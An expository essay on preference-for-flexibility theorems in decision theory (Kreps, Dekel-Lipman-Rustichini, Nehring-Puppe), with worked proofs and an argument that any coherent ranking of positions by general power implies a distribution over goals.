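# Preference for flexibility: what menu-choice theorems say about general power and distributions over goals

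## What does it mean to rank menus by flexibility?

In decision theory, the formal study of preference and choice, a person has a preference for flexibility when she would rather choose later from a wide selection than from a narrow one, sometimes even if she must give something up now. The economist David Kreps gave the idea its standard form in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He studied people who choose twice, first a set of options and later a single option from that set. He proved that if the first choice obeys a few simple conditions, it looks exactly as though the person were "uncertain about future tastes". In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), the economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini added lotteries to the options, which let them infer those future tastes from the first choice much more precisely.

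On the surface, these theorems are about shoppers and diners, but people also rank positions in life by what their holders could do. Most of us would say that a head of government has more power than a village councillor without first asking what either of them wants. If the theorems apply to such judgements, a person who ranks positions by power may be committed, knowingly or not, to a view about which goals matter and how probable each one is.

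### The restaurant

Suppose a woman must choose today which menu she will order from at a dinner several months away. Dekel and colleagues use this version of Kreps's setting. The dishes are the *outcomes*, the things she can finally choose. A *menu* is any non-empty set of outcomes, and picking one commits her to ordering something from it at the dinner. Three dishes make seven possible menus (three with one dish, three with two, and one with all three), and n dishes make 2ⁿ − 1.

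The theorist observes only how she ranks the menus and doesn't ask what she expects to feel like eating. The ranking is *complete* if, for any two menus A and B, she considers A at least as good as B, B at least as good as A, or both, in which case she is indifferent. It is *transitive* if, whenever she considers A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also considers A at least as good as C.

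Take first a diner who already knows. Her later taste gives fish a value of 3, pasta 2 and soup 1. She will order the best dish on whatever menu she has, so a menu is worth to her exactly what its best dish is worth:

V(A) = the highest value u(a) of any dish a in A.

The survey *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2001), by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, uses the name "indirect-utility criterion" for ranking menus by their best dish. Under this criterion, a combined menu is worth the same as the better of the two original menus, because its best dish was already the best dish on one of them. If a diner likes fish best, adding pasta and soup to a menu of fish gains her nothing.

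Now suppose a diner doesn't know which dish she will want, and the kitchen has only two, steak and chicken. With probability 0.9 she will want steak, so steak will be worth 1 to her and chicken 0. With probability 0.1 she will want chicken, and the values will be reversed. Each possible later preference is a *taste*, also called a "subjective state" in the literature. She picks the menu before she learns her taste and orders afterward.

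| Menu | Best dish if she wants steak (0.9) | Best dish if she wants chicken (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak only | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chicken only | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Steak and chicken | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The menu with both dishes beats each of the others, which no single known taste could bring about. In general, if taste t has probability p(t) and gives dish a the value u(a, t), then

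V(A) = the sum, over all tastes t, of p(t) × the highest u(a, t) of any dish a in A.

She finds the best dish under each taste, then averages their values. If she had to order before learning her taste, she would average first, find steak worth 0.9 and chicken 0.1, order the steak, and gain nothing from having chicken on the menu. Ordering after she learns her taste is worth an extra 0.1 to her.

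Any ranking of this form obeys *monotonicity*, the axiom that a menu is at least as good as any menu contained in it. Adding a dish may raise the best value available under a given taste but cannot lower it, because she is free to ignore the dish. Some people violate the axiom, since they may fear temptation or find a long menu harder to think about, so Dekel and colleagues drop it for most of their analysis.

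The union test is exact for complete, transitive and monotone rankings, at least when there are finitely many dishes. Suppose such a ranking never puts the union of two menus strictly above both. Take any menu, start with the dish that ranks highest on its own, and add the others one at a time. Each new dish on its own is no better than the menu so far. If adding it made the menu strictly better, the enlarged menu would rank above both of its parts, which we have ruled out. Monotonicity ensures that adding it doesn't make the menu worse. The full menu therefore ties with its best dish, so a single known taste explains the whole ranking. Conversely, if some union ranks strictly above both of its parts, no single taste can explain the ranking.

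A diner can prefer the longer menu without being in doubt about her tastes. Ahn and Sarver (2013) write in *Preference for flexibility and random choice* that the literature since Kreps has read a preference for flexibility as a sign that the person anticipates uncertain tastes, which is the natural reading of the steak and chicken example. Barberà and colleagues list other readings. A diner who is sure she prefers steak might still rank the longer menu first because she values having a choice as such, or because the kitchen might run out of steak. These two diners and one who is unsure of her tastes could all rank the three menus identically. Kreps's result should therefore keep its "as if", because he characterized a pattern of choice that several states of mind can produce.

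### Koopmans and the open doors

Tjalling Koopmans, an economist who worked on long-run planning, explored the idea before the theorem existed, in a 1962 discussion paper, *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, published in 1964. Soon afterwards, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, he described the paper as an attempt to express formally "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences". He was concerned about planners who must rank programmes that run far into the future, because a fixed ordering of consumption paths seems to require more knowledge of what people will later want than planners have.

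In the discussion at the same meeting, Koopmans described an ordering that allows for its own later revision. A decision maker with such an ordering would give up some satisfaction now "to leave open more doors in the future". For example, a planner choosing a stock of capital goods might prefer equipment that can serve many kinds of production, even though other equipment would be cheaper if he knew what the economy would produce. Koopmans told the meeting that his speculations "did not carry very far", and he thought the idea hard to formalize, though worth the effort. Kreps started from the ranking of menus, which a person can state today, instead of describing the future preferences directly.

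### From dinner to power

Koopmans's planner is really choosing what he will be able to do, rather than a dinner. Dekel and colleagues similarly remark in passing that one can treat a specification of control rights in a firm as a menu, because it restricts what the holder may do later. This idea extends easily to power in general if we describe a position by the menu of outcomes its holder can bring about. A prisoner's menu is short, while a rich person's contains most of the outcomes a poorer neighbour could bring about and many more.

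A position can be excellent for one purpose and useless for all others, so a measure of *general* power has to take many goals into account. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals". Its examples are money, which serves many goals, and physical restraint, which hinders most of them. The paper is about artificial agents, but its construction is the same as the diner's. A position offers a set of possible futures, one for each course of action open to the agent, and a goal is a rule that scores those futures. The power of a position is the score of its best future under each goal, averaged over a probability distribution on goals (with some adjustments that do not matter here). Turner and colleagues choose that distribution themselves, and they acknowledge that the answer depends on it. If all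 the probability is on the goal of ending up in a particular dead end, for example, that dead end comes out as the most powerful position.

In the restaurant example, the tastes are ones the diner herself might have later. When a person compares two offices of state by their power, the "tastes" are goals that some holder of the office might have. The person making the comparison may be sure what she herself will want, and she may never hold either office.

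Economists who write about freedom of choice have met the same problem. According to a survey by Barberà and colleagues, Amartya Sen objected to the axiom that all one-option menus offer equal freedom, which helps to support ranking menus by their number of options. A man who may only hop home on one leg and a man who may only walk home normally each have one option, but Sen thought it absurd to call them equally free, because effective freedom depends on what people prefer. The survey also reports that Jones and Sugden agree that preferences matter but deny that they must be the man's own. They use all the preferences that a reasonable person might have in his place. This is close to what "a wide range of goals" has to mean if the power in question is general.

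Turner and colleagues derive a ranking of positions from a goal distribution. The argument here goes in the opposite direction, in three steps.

1. Anyone with a coherent notion of general power can rank positions by it, and so ranks the menus of outcomes that those positions offer.
2. For such a ranking to be coherent is for it to obey the axioms: completeness, transitivity, monotonicity and the others that Kreps and his successors use.
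3. By the theorems, every ranking that obeys the axioms coincides with a ranking by expected best choice under some set of goals with a probability for each. So every coherent ranking of positions by general power contains an implicit goal distribution.

If the argument works, anyone who claims to measure power neutrally, with no opinion about what the power is for, is mistaken about their own ranking.

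Part of the argument's appeal comes from its resemblance to Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, which showed that people whose preferences over uncertain prospects obey certain axioms act as if they had subjective probabilities. Dekel and colleagues draw this parallel, noting that Kreps infers a person's view of what might happen from her taste for flexibility, much as Savage inferred probabilities from her bets. They also point out that a theorem like Savage's can be used either to justify talk of probabilities, on the ground that the behaviour in question obeys the axioms, or to find which axiom to reject. Daniel Ellsberg did the latter when he identified the axiom that makes Savage's theory rule out aversion to uncertainty. The claim that coherence *means* obeying the axioms can be defended or challenged in the same two ways.

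A nearer precedent is work by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, described by Barberà and colleagues, that starts with a ranking of menus by freedom that is not derived from preferences over single options. They used Kreps's theorem to show that a set of preference orderings can be inferred from the ranking alone, provided the number of outcomes is finite and the ranking satisfies monotonicity and one consistency condition. Adding menu B to menu A then brings no extra freedom exactly when, under every ordering in the set, each option in B has a match in A that is at least as good. The set need not be unique. It also has no probabilities attached, so it is not by itself a goal distribution.

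### Goals, probabilities and stakes

A ranking might contain a *list* of the goals that count when we compare positions, a *probability* for each goal on the list, and a view of the *stakes*, meaning how much it matters under each goal whether the holder gets the best outcome or a poor one. A goal distribution, in the sense that the argument needs, consists of the list and the probabilities. The stakes are separate, but they enter the calculation at the same point as the probabilities and are easy to confuse with them.

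Two diners can have the same list of possible tastes and agree on every comparison of menus, yet disagree about how probable the tastes are. The diner in the steak and chicken example had a 0.9 chance of wanting steak and a 0.1 chance of wanting chicken, and getting the right dish was worth 1 either way. A second diner thinks the two tastes are equally likely, but she cares more about steak when she wants it than about chicken when she wants that. The right dish is worth 1.8 to her in the first case and 0.2 in the second, and the wrong dish is still worth nothing. She values the steak menu at 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, the chicken menu at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the menu with both dishes at 1. These are the same values the first diner gives the menus.

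The same thing can happen with power. Suppose one post lets its holder stop an epidemic, another lets its holder redesign the national stamps, and somebody ranks the first post higher. That person may think holders are more likely to want to stop an epidemic, or may think both wishes are equally likely but that stopping the epidemic matters far more. Ahn and Sarver identify the probabilities of tastes separately from the magnitudes of utility, but they do so by combining the ranking of menus with a record of what the person later picks from them. Someone who has only ranked positions by power has not supplied such a record.

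## What did Kreps prove, and how does the proof build the tastes?

Kreps assumed that there are finitely many outcomes and that the ranking of menus is complete, transitive and monotone. He then added one more condition, about options that are worth nothing. With ~ for indifference and ∪ for the union of two menus, it reads

if A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C.

Under Kreps's *consistency axiom*, if adding some options to a menu is worth nothing, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first is worth nothing too. A diner who gains nothing from adding soup to a menu with fish also gains nothing from adding it to a menu with fish and pasta.

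In *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, Nehring and Puppe (1999) restate the axiom for one option at a time, requiring that an option that improves a menu also improve every smaller menu inside it. The two wordings are equivalent for transitive and monotone rankings. They argue that if an option brings variety that a long menu lacks, a shorter menu made from the same dishes lacks it too.

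The axiom is also called *ordinal submodularity*. A numerical measure of menus is submodular when the gain from adding a given option never grows as the menu gets longer. A ranking alone doesn't give the sizes of gains, so the axiom requires only that a gain of zero stays zero. *Ordinal notions of submodularity* (2008) shows that, for transitive and monotone rankings, two versions of Kreps's condition are equivalent to each other and to a weakened form of a condition that the economists Milgrom and Shannon had used for a different purpose.

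Kreps's Theorem 1 says that a complete and transitive ranking of menus obeys monotonicity and the consistency axiom if and only if it has an *additive representation*. That means there is a finite set S of tastes, and a number U(a, s) for the worth of each outcome a under each taste s, such that the ranking orders menus by

V(A) = the sum, over all tastes s in S, of the highest U(a, s) of any outcome a in A.

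This is again the expected value of the best choice, with the probabilities absorbed into the U values. Dekel and colleagues point out that one can also treat the tastes as equally likely.

Theorem 1′ replaces the sum with a looser rule:

V(A) = u(best value in A under the first taste, …, best value in A under the last taste).

The function u, called the *aggregator*, must be strictly increasing, meaning that it rises whenever the best value under at least one taste rises and none falls. Kreps showed that a ranking has an *ordinal representation* of this kind exactly when it satisfies the same two axioms. Any ranking with this looser representation therefore also has the additive one, even though requiring a sum seems much more restrictive.

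### A ranking that breaks the axiom

Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c, and the full menu is better than the other six menus, which all tie. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it is monotone because no menu is worse than a menu inside it. But it violates the consistency axiom, because adding b to {a} brings no improvement, while adding b to {a, c} produces the full menu, which is better.

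No sum over tastes could produce such a ranking. Adding b to {a} cannot lower the best value under any taste, so if the sum does not change, the best value does not change under any taste. Outcome a must then be at least as good as b under every taste. Since a is also on the menu {a, c}, adding b there cannot raise the best value under any taste either, so the full menu would have to tie with {a, c}.

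The ranking would make sense if a, b and c were three keys that were all needed to open a safe. But the keys are not outcomes in the required sense, because their owner will use all three instead of picking one. The difference matters a good deal for power. A list of what an office holder *has* (votes, money, a police force) will often include two items that are useless apart and valuable together. The axiom is plausible for a list of what the holder can *bring about*, because the outcomes on it already take into account any combining of resources, and only one of them will happen.

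### Domination and closed sets

The proof is constructive, in that it builds a set of tastes out of the ranking itself. An example from Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, makes it easier to follow. Their Bob is choosing among menus drawn from three options. He is sure which option he will like least, but he doesn't know which of the other two he will like best. Call the options fish, pasta and soup, with soup the certain loser, and suppose in addition that Bob ranks fish alone above pasta alone. His ranking of the seven menus then has four levels:

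1. fish and pasta; fish, pasta and soup
2. fish; fish and soup
3. pasta; pasta and soup
4. soup

The proof starts by defining a relation between menus. Menu A *dominates* menu B if A ~ A ∪ B, that is, if someone who has A gains nothing from being offered B as well. For Bob, fish dominates soup. He ranks fish above pasta too, but fish doesn't dominate pasta, because he would rather have both on the menu.

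The consistency axiom gives this relation two properties. First, if A dominates both B and C, then A dominates B ∪ C. Since A ~ A ∪ B, the axiom lets us add C to both sides, so A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C. And since A ~ A ∪ C, we get A ~ A ∪ B ∪ C. Second, domination is transitive. Suppose A dominates B and B dominates C. Since B ~ B ∪ C, the axiom lets us add A to both sides, so A ∪ B ~ A ∪ B ∪ C. And since A ~ A ∪ B, we get A ~ A ∪ B ∪ C. The menu A ∪ C contains A and is contained in A ∪ B ∪ C, so by monotonicity it ties with both, and A dominates C.

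The first property guarantees that every menu A has a largest set that it dominates. Kreps forms this set, f(A), by pooling everything A dominates. A ties with f(A) because A dominates f(A) and f(A) contains A. For Bob, f(fish) is fish and soup, and f(fish and pasta) is all three dishes. The ranking of the three keys fails here because {a} dominates both {b} and {c}, so the pool is the full menu, but {a} does not tie with the full menu.

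As Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique explain, f is a *closure operator*, a kind of function that mathematicians first studied in topology, where closing a set means adding the points that lie arbitrarily near it. A closure operator has three defining properties:

- The set f(A) contains A.
- Applying f a second time adds nothing. Anything that f(A) dominates, A dominates too, by transitivity, so it was already in the pool.
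- If one menu contains another, its closure contains the other's closure. The larger menu dominates the smaller one, and therefore everything that the smaller one dominates.

A menu is *closed* if f(A) = A, meaning that adding any missing outcome would make it strictly better. Bob has four closed menus: soup; fish and soup; pasta and soup; and the full menu. Fish alone is not closed, because adding soup would not make it strictly better.

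The proof also needs the fact that a closed set ranks strictly above any smaller closed set it contains. Monotonicity means it can't rank lower. If the two tied, the smaller set would dominate the larger and, being closed, would have to contain it, which is impossible.

### One taste for each closed set

Kreps now creates one taste for every closed set. The taste for the set s gives every outcome in s a value of 0 and every other outcome a value of 1. A menu therefore satisfies this taste unless all its outcomes are in s.

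This gives Bob four tastes. Under the taste for the closed set "soup", he is satisfied by either fish or pasta. Under the one for "fish and soup", he is satisfied only by pasta, and under the one for "pasta and soup", only by fish. The fourth taste, for the full menu, can't be satisfied because no dish lies outside that menu. It doesn't affect how Bob ranks menus, since they all fail to satisfy it equally.

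A dominates B exactly when A satisfies every taste that B satisfies. Suppose first that A dominates B. If A fails to satisfy a taste s, then A lies inside s. Because s is closed, f(A) also lies inside s. B is part of f(A), so B fails to satisfy s too. Conversely, suppose A satisfies every taste that B satisfies. A does not satisfy the taste given by its own closure, f(A), so B cannot satisfy it either. B therefore lies inside f(A), which means that A dominates B.

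To complete the proof of Theorem 1′, we give each menu a row of ones and zeros showing which tastes it satisfies. Two menus with the same row have the same closure and therefore tie. If A's row has a one wherever B's does, and at least one more, then A's closure is strictly larger than B's, and A ranks strictly higher. So the aggregator only needs to assign each row the rank of the menus that have it, which makes it strictly increasing on the rows that menus produce.

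Nehring and Puppe show why two-grade tastes suffice, even though they look crude next to the tastes people have. They compare a menu only with larger menus that contain it, and they pool several rankings by treating the larger menu as strictly better if it is strictly better in any of them. The pooled ranking still obeys both axioms. The simplest non-trivial rankings that obey the axioms each come from a single two-grade taste, and every other non-trivial ranking that obeys them is a pool of these. Two-grade tastes with nested closed sets can also merge into a finer ordering. For Bob, the sequence "soup", "fish and soup", "full menu" merges into a taste for pasta first, fish second and soup last. Replacing "fish and soup" with "pasta and soup" puts fish first and pasta second. Bob was unsure between these two orderings at the start, so the same ranking fits more than one set of tastes, which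 Kreps took up in his Theorem 2.

The proof builds the tastes using only comparisons between a menu and a larger one that contains it. It doesn't use Bob's preference for fish alone over pasta alone. In the case of power, the list of goals would likewise come entirely from judgements about whether a position gains any power when more outcomes come within its reach. Ranking a general above a judge, when each can do things the other cannot, would affect only the weights on the goals and add nothing to the list.

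### Weights, from the best menus downward

An additive representation needs a positive weight on each taste, chosen so that better menus satisfy tastes with a greater total weight. A menu's *shortfall* is the total weight of the tastes it misses. Better menus must therefore have smaller shortfalls, and menus that tie must have equal ones.

A menu and its closure miss the same tastes, so the weights only have to rank the closed sets correctly. The shortfall of a closed set s is the weight on s plus the weights on all the closed sets that strictly contain it. Those larger sets rank strictly higher, as shown above, so if we assign weights from the top of the ranking down, their weights are already set when we reach s.

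The remaining steps are routine. At each level of the ranking, we pick a target shortfall that is bigger than every shortfall so far and bigger than the weight any closed set at this level inherits from the larger ones. We then give each closed set at this level the weight that brings it up to the target. This weight is positive because the target exceeds what the set inherits. Sets that tie reach the same target, though they may need different weights to do so. The calculation for Bob follows.

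| Closed set | What satisfies its taste | Weight inherited from larger closed sets | Target shortfall | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, pasta and soup | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fish and soup | Pasta | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasta and soup | Fish | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Soup | Fish or pasta | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The weights sum to 5. Fish and pasta together satisfy tastes with a total weight of 4, fish alone 3, pasta alone 2 and soup 0, which matches Bob's ranking. Multiplying the ones in each taste by its weight gives the numbers U(a, s) of Theorem 1, which completes the proof.

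With finitely many outcomes, the additive form follows from the axioms, so the third step of the argument about power has that much support. But whoever does the calculation chooses the targets. If the target at Bob's third level had been 100 instead of 3, the taste for fish alone would have had weight 99, and after an adjustment to the last row the ranking of menus would have been the same. Given these four tastes, Bob's ranking implies that the taste for fish alone outweighs the taste for pasta alone, but it doesn't determine whether the ratio is 2 to 1 or 99 to 1.

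### Counting options

Perhaps the simplest neutral measure of a position is the number of outcomes it offers. Dekel and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, in which any larger menu beats any smaller one and menus of the same size tie. A person who ranks menus this way seems to have no view about what anyone might want.

The ranking obeys both axioms. It is monotone, and it satisfies the consistency axiom almost trivially, because adding options improves a menu unless the menu already has them all. For the same reason, every menu is closed. The proof therefore creates seven tastes, one for each non-empty set of outcomes, and determines their weights from the top down.

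| Closed sets | How many | Weight inherited by each | Target shortfall | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| {a}, {b}, {c} | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The set {a} inherits a weight of 3 because three larger closed sets contain it, namely {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. With these targets every taste has weight 1, so the value of a menu is the number of tastes it satisfies. The menu {a} satisfies the three tastes whose closed sets leave out a, namely {b}, {c} and {b, c}. The menu {a, b} satisfies all but the tastes for {a, b} and {a, b, c}. The full menu satisfies all but the taste for {a, b, c}, which no menu satisfies. Menus of one, two and three outcomes therefore satisfy 3, 5 and 6 of the seven tastes, which matches the person's original ranking.

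In these numbers the second outcome adds 2 and the third adds 1. These diminishing returns come from the additive form rather than from the ranking by number of options. Under any given taste, adding an outcome to a menu raises its best value by no more than adding it to a smaller menu contained in the first. Suppose the person had rated the power of menus with one, two and three outcomes at 1, 2 and 4. No set of tastes could produce those ratings as a sum of best values, since the third outcome adds more than the second. The theorem still applies to her, because the sums have to reproduce only her ranking of the menus, and 3, 5 and 6 give the same ranking as 1, 2 and 4. By setting each target below the top high enough, the proof stretches the lower end of the scale until returns diminish.

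Once the shortfalls are known, *Möbius inversion* is a quicker way to find the weights. It recovers each weight from totals over nested sets by adding and subtracting in turn. For instance, the weight on {a} is the shortfall of {a}, minus those of {a, b} and {a, c}, plus that of the full menu, or 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. In *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, Nehring (1999) used a version of this technique from the theory of belief functions to give a simple proof of Kreps's result. Belief functions generalise probabilities by dropping the rule that they must add up.

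### What "strictly increasing" rules out

Theorem 1′ expresses the value of a menu as a function, the aggregator, of the menu's best values under various tastes. Kreps remarked that this form restricts the ranking of menus only if the aggregator must be strictly increasing.

To see why, suppose each outcome has a taste that it alone satisfies. With three outcomes, the menu {a, b} produces the row 1, 1, 0, and the menu {c} produces 0, 0, 1. Each row identifies its menu, so an aggregator that can be any function can assign each row whatever value its menu needs. Any complete and transitive ranking of the menus therefore fits this format, including one that ranks shorter menus above longer ones.

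If the aggregator must never fall as best values rise, monotonicity returns, but the consistency axiom can still fail. The ranking of the three keys is an example. If the aggregator takes the *lowest* of the three best values, using the same three tastes, the full menu gets 1 and every other menu gets 0, which reproduces the ranking exactly. A person who used this minimum rule would judge a menu by the taste it satisfies least. Dekel and colleagues mention the rule, which is weakly but not strictly increasing, as a potentially interesting model that Kreps's requirements exclude. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that this kind of extreme pessimism can account for every monotone ranking.

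When the aggregator is strictly increasing, a gain under one taste always raises the menu's value, however badly the menu does under the others. If adding b to {a} doesn't raise its value, then b brought no gain under any taste, and the consistency axiom follows by the argument used earlier for sums. Someone who accepts the axiom for power agrees that a position gains power whenever it becomes better for at least one relevant goal and worse for none.

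Once the aggregator is strictly increasing, requiring it to be a sum excludes no further rankings. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with three outcomes, a, b and c, and three tastes. Under each taste, a different outcome is worth 2 and the other two are worth 1. The aggregator multiplies a menu's best values under the first two tastes and adds its best value under the third. A gain under the first taste therefore matters more when the best value under the second is higher, and no rescaling of the result turns the rule into a sum over these tastes. But adding the best values under three other tastes gives the same ranking of menus. The outcomes a, b and c are worth 3, 0 and 1 under the first of these tastes, 0, 3 and 1 under the second, and 4, 4 and 5 under the third.

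| Menu | Multiply, then add (original tastes) | Plain sum (new tastes) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one outcome | 3 | 7 |
| {a, c} or {b, c} | 4 | 9 |
| {a, b} | 5 | 10 |
| {a, b, c} | 6 | 11 |

The two columns put the menus in the same order. A person could believe that goals interact, so that serving one well makes it more important to serve another, and we could not tell from her ranking of menus. This complicates the argument about power, because a finite ranking that obeys the axioms can always be described as ranking menus by their expected best choice, but it can also be described without any expectation.

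### Infinitely many outcomes

With infinitely many outcomes, a ranking can have an ordinal representation but no additive one, and Kreps gave an example. His proof for the finite case suggests where the difficulty could arise. It starts with the best menus and works downward, and an infinite ranking may have menus that it can't reach in a finite number of steps.

An example with infinitely many outcomes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, shows how this can happen. Among menus that lack only finitely many outcomes, those that lack fewer rank higher, and those that lack equally many tie. All of these menus rank above every menu that lacks infinitely many outcomes. Menus in that lower group are ranked by the total score of the outcomes they contain, where outcome 1 scores 1/2, outcome 2 scores 1/4, outcome 3 scores 1/8 and so on.

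Adding a missing outcome always makes a menu strictly better in this ranking, so both axioms hold. The ranking also has an ordinal representation, in which each outcome has a taste that it alone satisfies. The aggregator returns 2 + 1/(k + 1) for a menu that lacks k outcomes, with k finite. For any other menu it returns the sum of the scores, which is less than 1. The result rises whenever the menu satisfies one more taste.

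Suppose that a sum over tastes also represented the ranking, with a finite value for every menu. Let d be how much more the full menu is worth than a menu that lacks one outcome. Returns diminish in any such sum, so restoring an outcome to a menu that lacks two or more must add at least d. A menu that lacks k outcomes is therefore worth at least k × d less than the full menu. The menu of all even-numbered outcomes lacks infinitely many, so it ranks below every menu that lacks only finitely many. Its value would have to fall short of the full menu's by more than k × d for every k, which is impossible for a finite value. Replacing the sum with an integral over infinitely many tastes does not help, because returns diminish there too.

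Kreps's theorems therefore guarantee an additive form only when the positions draw on a finite list of outcomes. Someone who thinks of power as open-ended, with an infinite list of outcomes that positions might make possible, could satisfy every axiom so far and still have a ranking that can't be represented as the expected value of the best choice.

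## How many different sets of tastes fit the same ranking?

Kreps's theorem establishes only that some set of tastes fits each ranking. His proof builds one such set, but others may fit equally well. This matters for the argument about power because we can't ask how probable a person thinks each goal is until we know which goals she considers possible.

### Two sets with no taste in common

Dekel and colleagues give two sets of tastes that both fit the person who ranks menus drawn from three outcomes by how many they contain. Under each *specialist* taste, one outcome is worth 2 and the other two are worth 1. Under each *rotating* taste, the three outcomes are worth 2, 1 and 0, in an order that rotates from one taste to the next.

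| Outcome | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Specialist 3 | Rotating 1 | Rotating 2 | Rotating 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

To value a menu, we take its best outcome under each taste and add up the three numbers.

| Menu | Sum over specialist tastes | Sum over rotating tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Any one outcome | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |
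| Any two outcomes | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |
| All three | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |

Both sums rank longer menus above shorter ones and menus of the same length equally. But the two sets share no taste, because every specialist taste has a tie between two outcomes and no rotating taste does.

Suppose that a is a railway, b a hospital and c a dam, and that a provincial governor can build only one of them. Someone ranks governors by how many of the three they could choose from. She may believe that each governor wants one of the projects and is indifferent between the other two. Or she may believe that those who want the railway would settle for the dam, those who want the dam would settle for the hospital, and those who want the hospital would settle for the railway. Her ranking fits both beliefs, even though they attribute different tastes to the governors.

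It also fits the two sets pooled together, which give sums of 7, 10 and 12. Dekel and colleagues point out that one person's tastes can therefore be a strict subset of another's even though both rank every menu the same way, so we can't measure how unsure someone is about the future by counting the tastes in her representation. They also worry that the lack of uniqueness weakens the claim that a person acts as if she had a coherent list of possible tastes in mind, since part of the appeal of Savage's theorem is that its probabilities are unique. They add that economists who want to model several people at once need to describe what those people know and believe in common, which is hard if nobody can identify the list of tastes those beliefs are about.

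They add in a footnote that uniqueness may not be needed in principle. Rescaling a person's utility for money changes neither her choices between gambles nor the standard measure of her aversion to risk. Perhaps the many sets of tastes that fit a ranking of menus also have something in common.

### Which sets are admissible

Kreps's Theorem 2 states which sets of tastes can represent a given ranking. Menu A dominates menu B when someone who has A gains nothing from being offered B as well. For a set of tastes to represent the ranking, A must dominate B if and only if the best outcome in A is at least as good as the best outcome in B under every taste in the set. Any set that meets this condition works in an ordinal representation, by the same argument that completed the proof of Theorem 1′.

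Dekel and colleagues doubt that anyone can simply or usefully describe all the changes of tastes that leave a ranking intact. But the test is easy to apply to the ranking by length. Under this ranking, adding a missing outcome always improves a menu, so even a menu with every other outcome does not dominate the one it lacks. Each outcome must therefore be the sole favourite under at least one taste, and any set of tastes that meets this condition fits the ranking.

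If we look only at the order of the outcomes and exclude complete indifference, there are 12 possible tastes for three outcomes. Each outcome is the sole favourite in three of them, and two outcomes tie for best in the other three. To fit the ranking, a set must include at least one of the three tastes that favour each outcome, which allows 7 × 7 × 7 combinations. It can also include any or none of the three tastes with a tie for best, which multiplies the total by 8. So 2,744 of the 4,095 possible non-empty sets of tastes fit the ranking.

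A person who ranks by length still has a view about goals. To be admissible, each of the 2,744 sets had to include, for every outcome on her list, a goal that this outcome serves better than any other does. She must therefore count such a goal even for a trivial outcome, such as a new set of national stamps. If she thinks no goal worth counting puts the stamps first, she should not rank positions by the number of outcomes they offer. But we cannot tell from her ranking what comes second under any of these goals, or whether anything does.

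### Changing the tastes to get a sum

The count above allows any strictly increasing aggregator. Requiring the aggregator to add best values leaves 2,042 sets, including the specialist and rotating ones. Some sets are excluded because a taste that ranks a over b over c puts both a and b above c, and the sums match the ranking by length only if other tastes in the set do the same for the other two pairs.

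The rule from Dekel and colleagues discussed with Theorem 1′, which multiplies two best values and adds a third, gives a ranking that no sum of best values under the same tastes can reproduce. It uses the three specialist tastes, and it ranks all one-outcome menus equally but {a, b} above {a, c} and {b, c}. In a sum, the one-outcome menus tie only if having the favourite rather than another outcome adds the same amount under each taste. Every two-outcome menu then gains that amount twice, so those menus all tie too.

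The sum that works uses different tastes. One ranks a over c over b, another ranks b over c over a, and the third ranks c first with a and b tied behind it. Because c is the second choice under two of them, adding c to {a} or to {b} gains less than before, so {a, b} ranks above {a, c} and {b, c}.

Someone who thinks goals never interact can therefore still have the ranking that seemed to show them interacting, if she also thinks that people who want a or b would accept c instead. The additive form depends on which tastes we chose and need not match how she thinks goals combine.

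### A coin toss between menus

Two additive representations of the same ranking can space the menus' values differently. Suppose there are three equally likely goals, each satisfied only by its own outcome. These are the specialist tastes again, on a scale from 0 to 1. A menu of one, two or three outcomes then has a 1/3, 2/3 or 1 chance of containing the wanted outcome. Kreps's construction gave seven tastes for the same ranking, and if those are equally likely, the values are 3/7, 5/7 and 6/7.

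Now let a fair coin decide whether someone gets a one-outcome menu or the full menu.

| Prospect | One goal per outcome | Kreps's seven tastes |
|---|---|---|
| One-outcome menu | 1/3 | 3/7 |
| Two-outcome menu | 2/3 | 5/7 |
| Full menu | 1 | 6/7 |
| Coin toss between one outcome and all three | 2/3 | 4.5/7 |

The coin toss is exactly as good as a two-outcome menu with one goal per outcome, but worse with the seven tastes. Both representations rank all the menus the same way, so we can't determine from any ranking of menus which representation is right about the toss.

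Kreps remarked that the probabilities in his representation have no real significance. In a survey, Dekel et al. (1998) make a similar observation about a later version of his model, in which a contract gives the person a menu for each state of the world she can foresee. One can read the sum over tastes as an expectation in which all tastes are equally likely, or just as a sum.

Nehring had people rank uncertain prospects of menus. In Savage's theory, an *act* assigns a consequence to each state of the world. Nehring's acts assign a menu to each state. For example, an official's act might let her choose from all three projects if her party wins the election and give her only the railway if it loses. If her ranking of acts obeys Savage's axioms, it yields a probability for each state and a numerical value for each menu. Only the unit and zero of those values are arbitrary. The probabilities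 are about states rather than tastes, so the probability that her party wins does not yet give the probability that anybody will want a railway.

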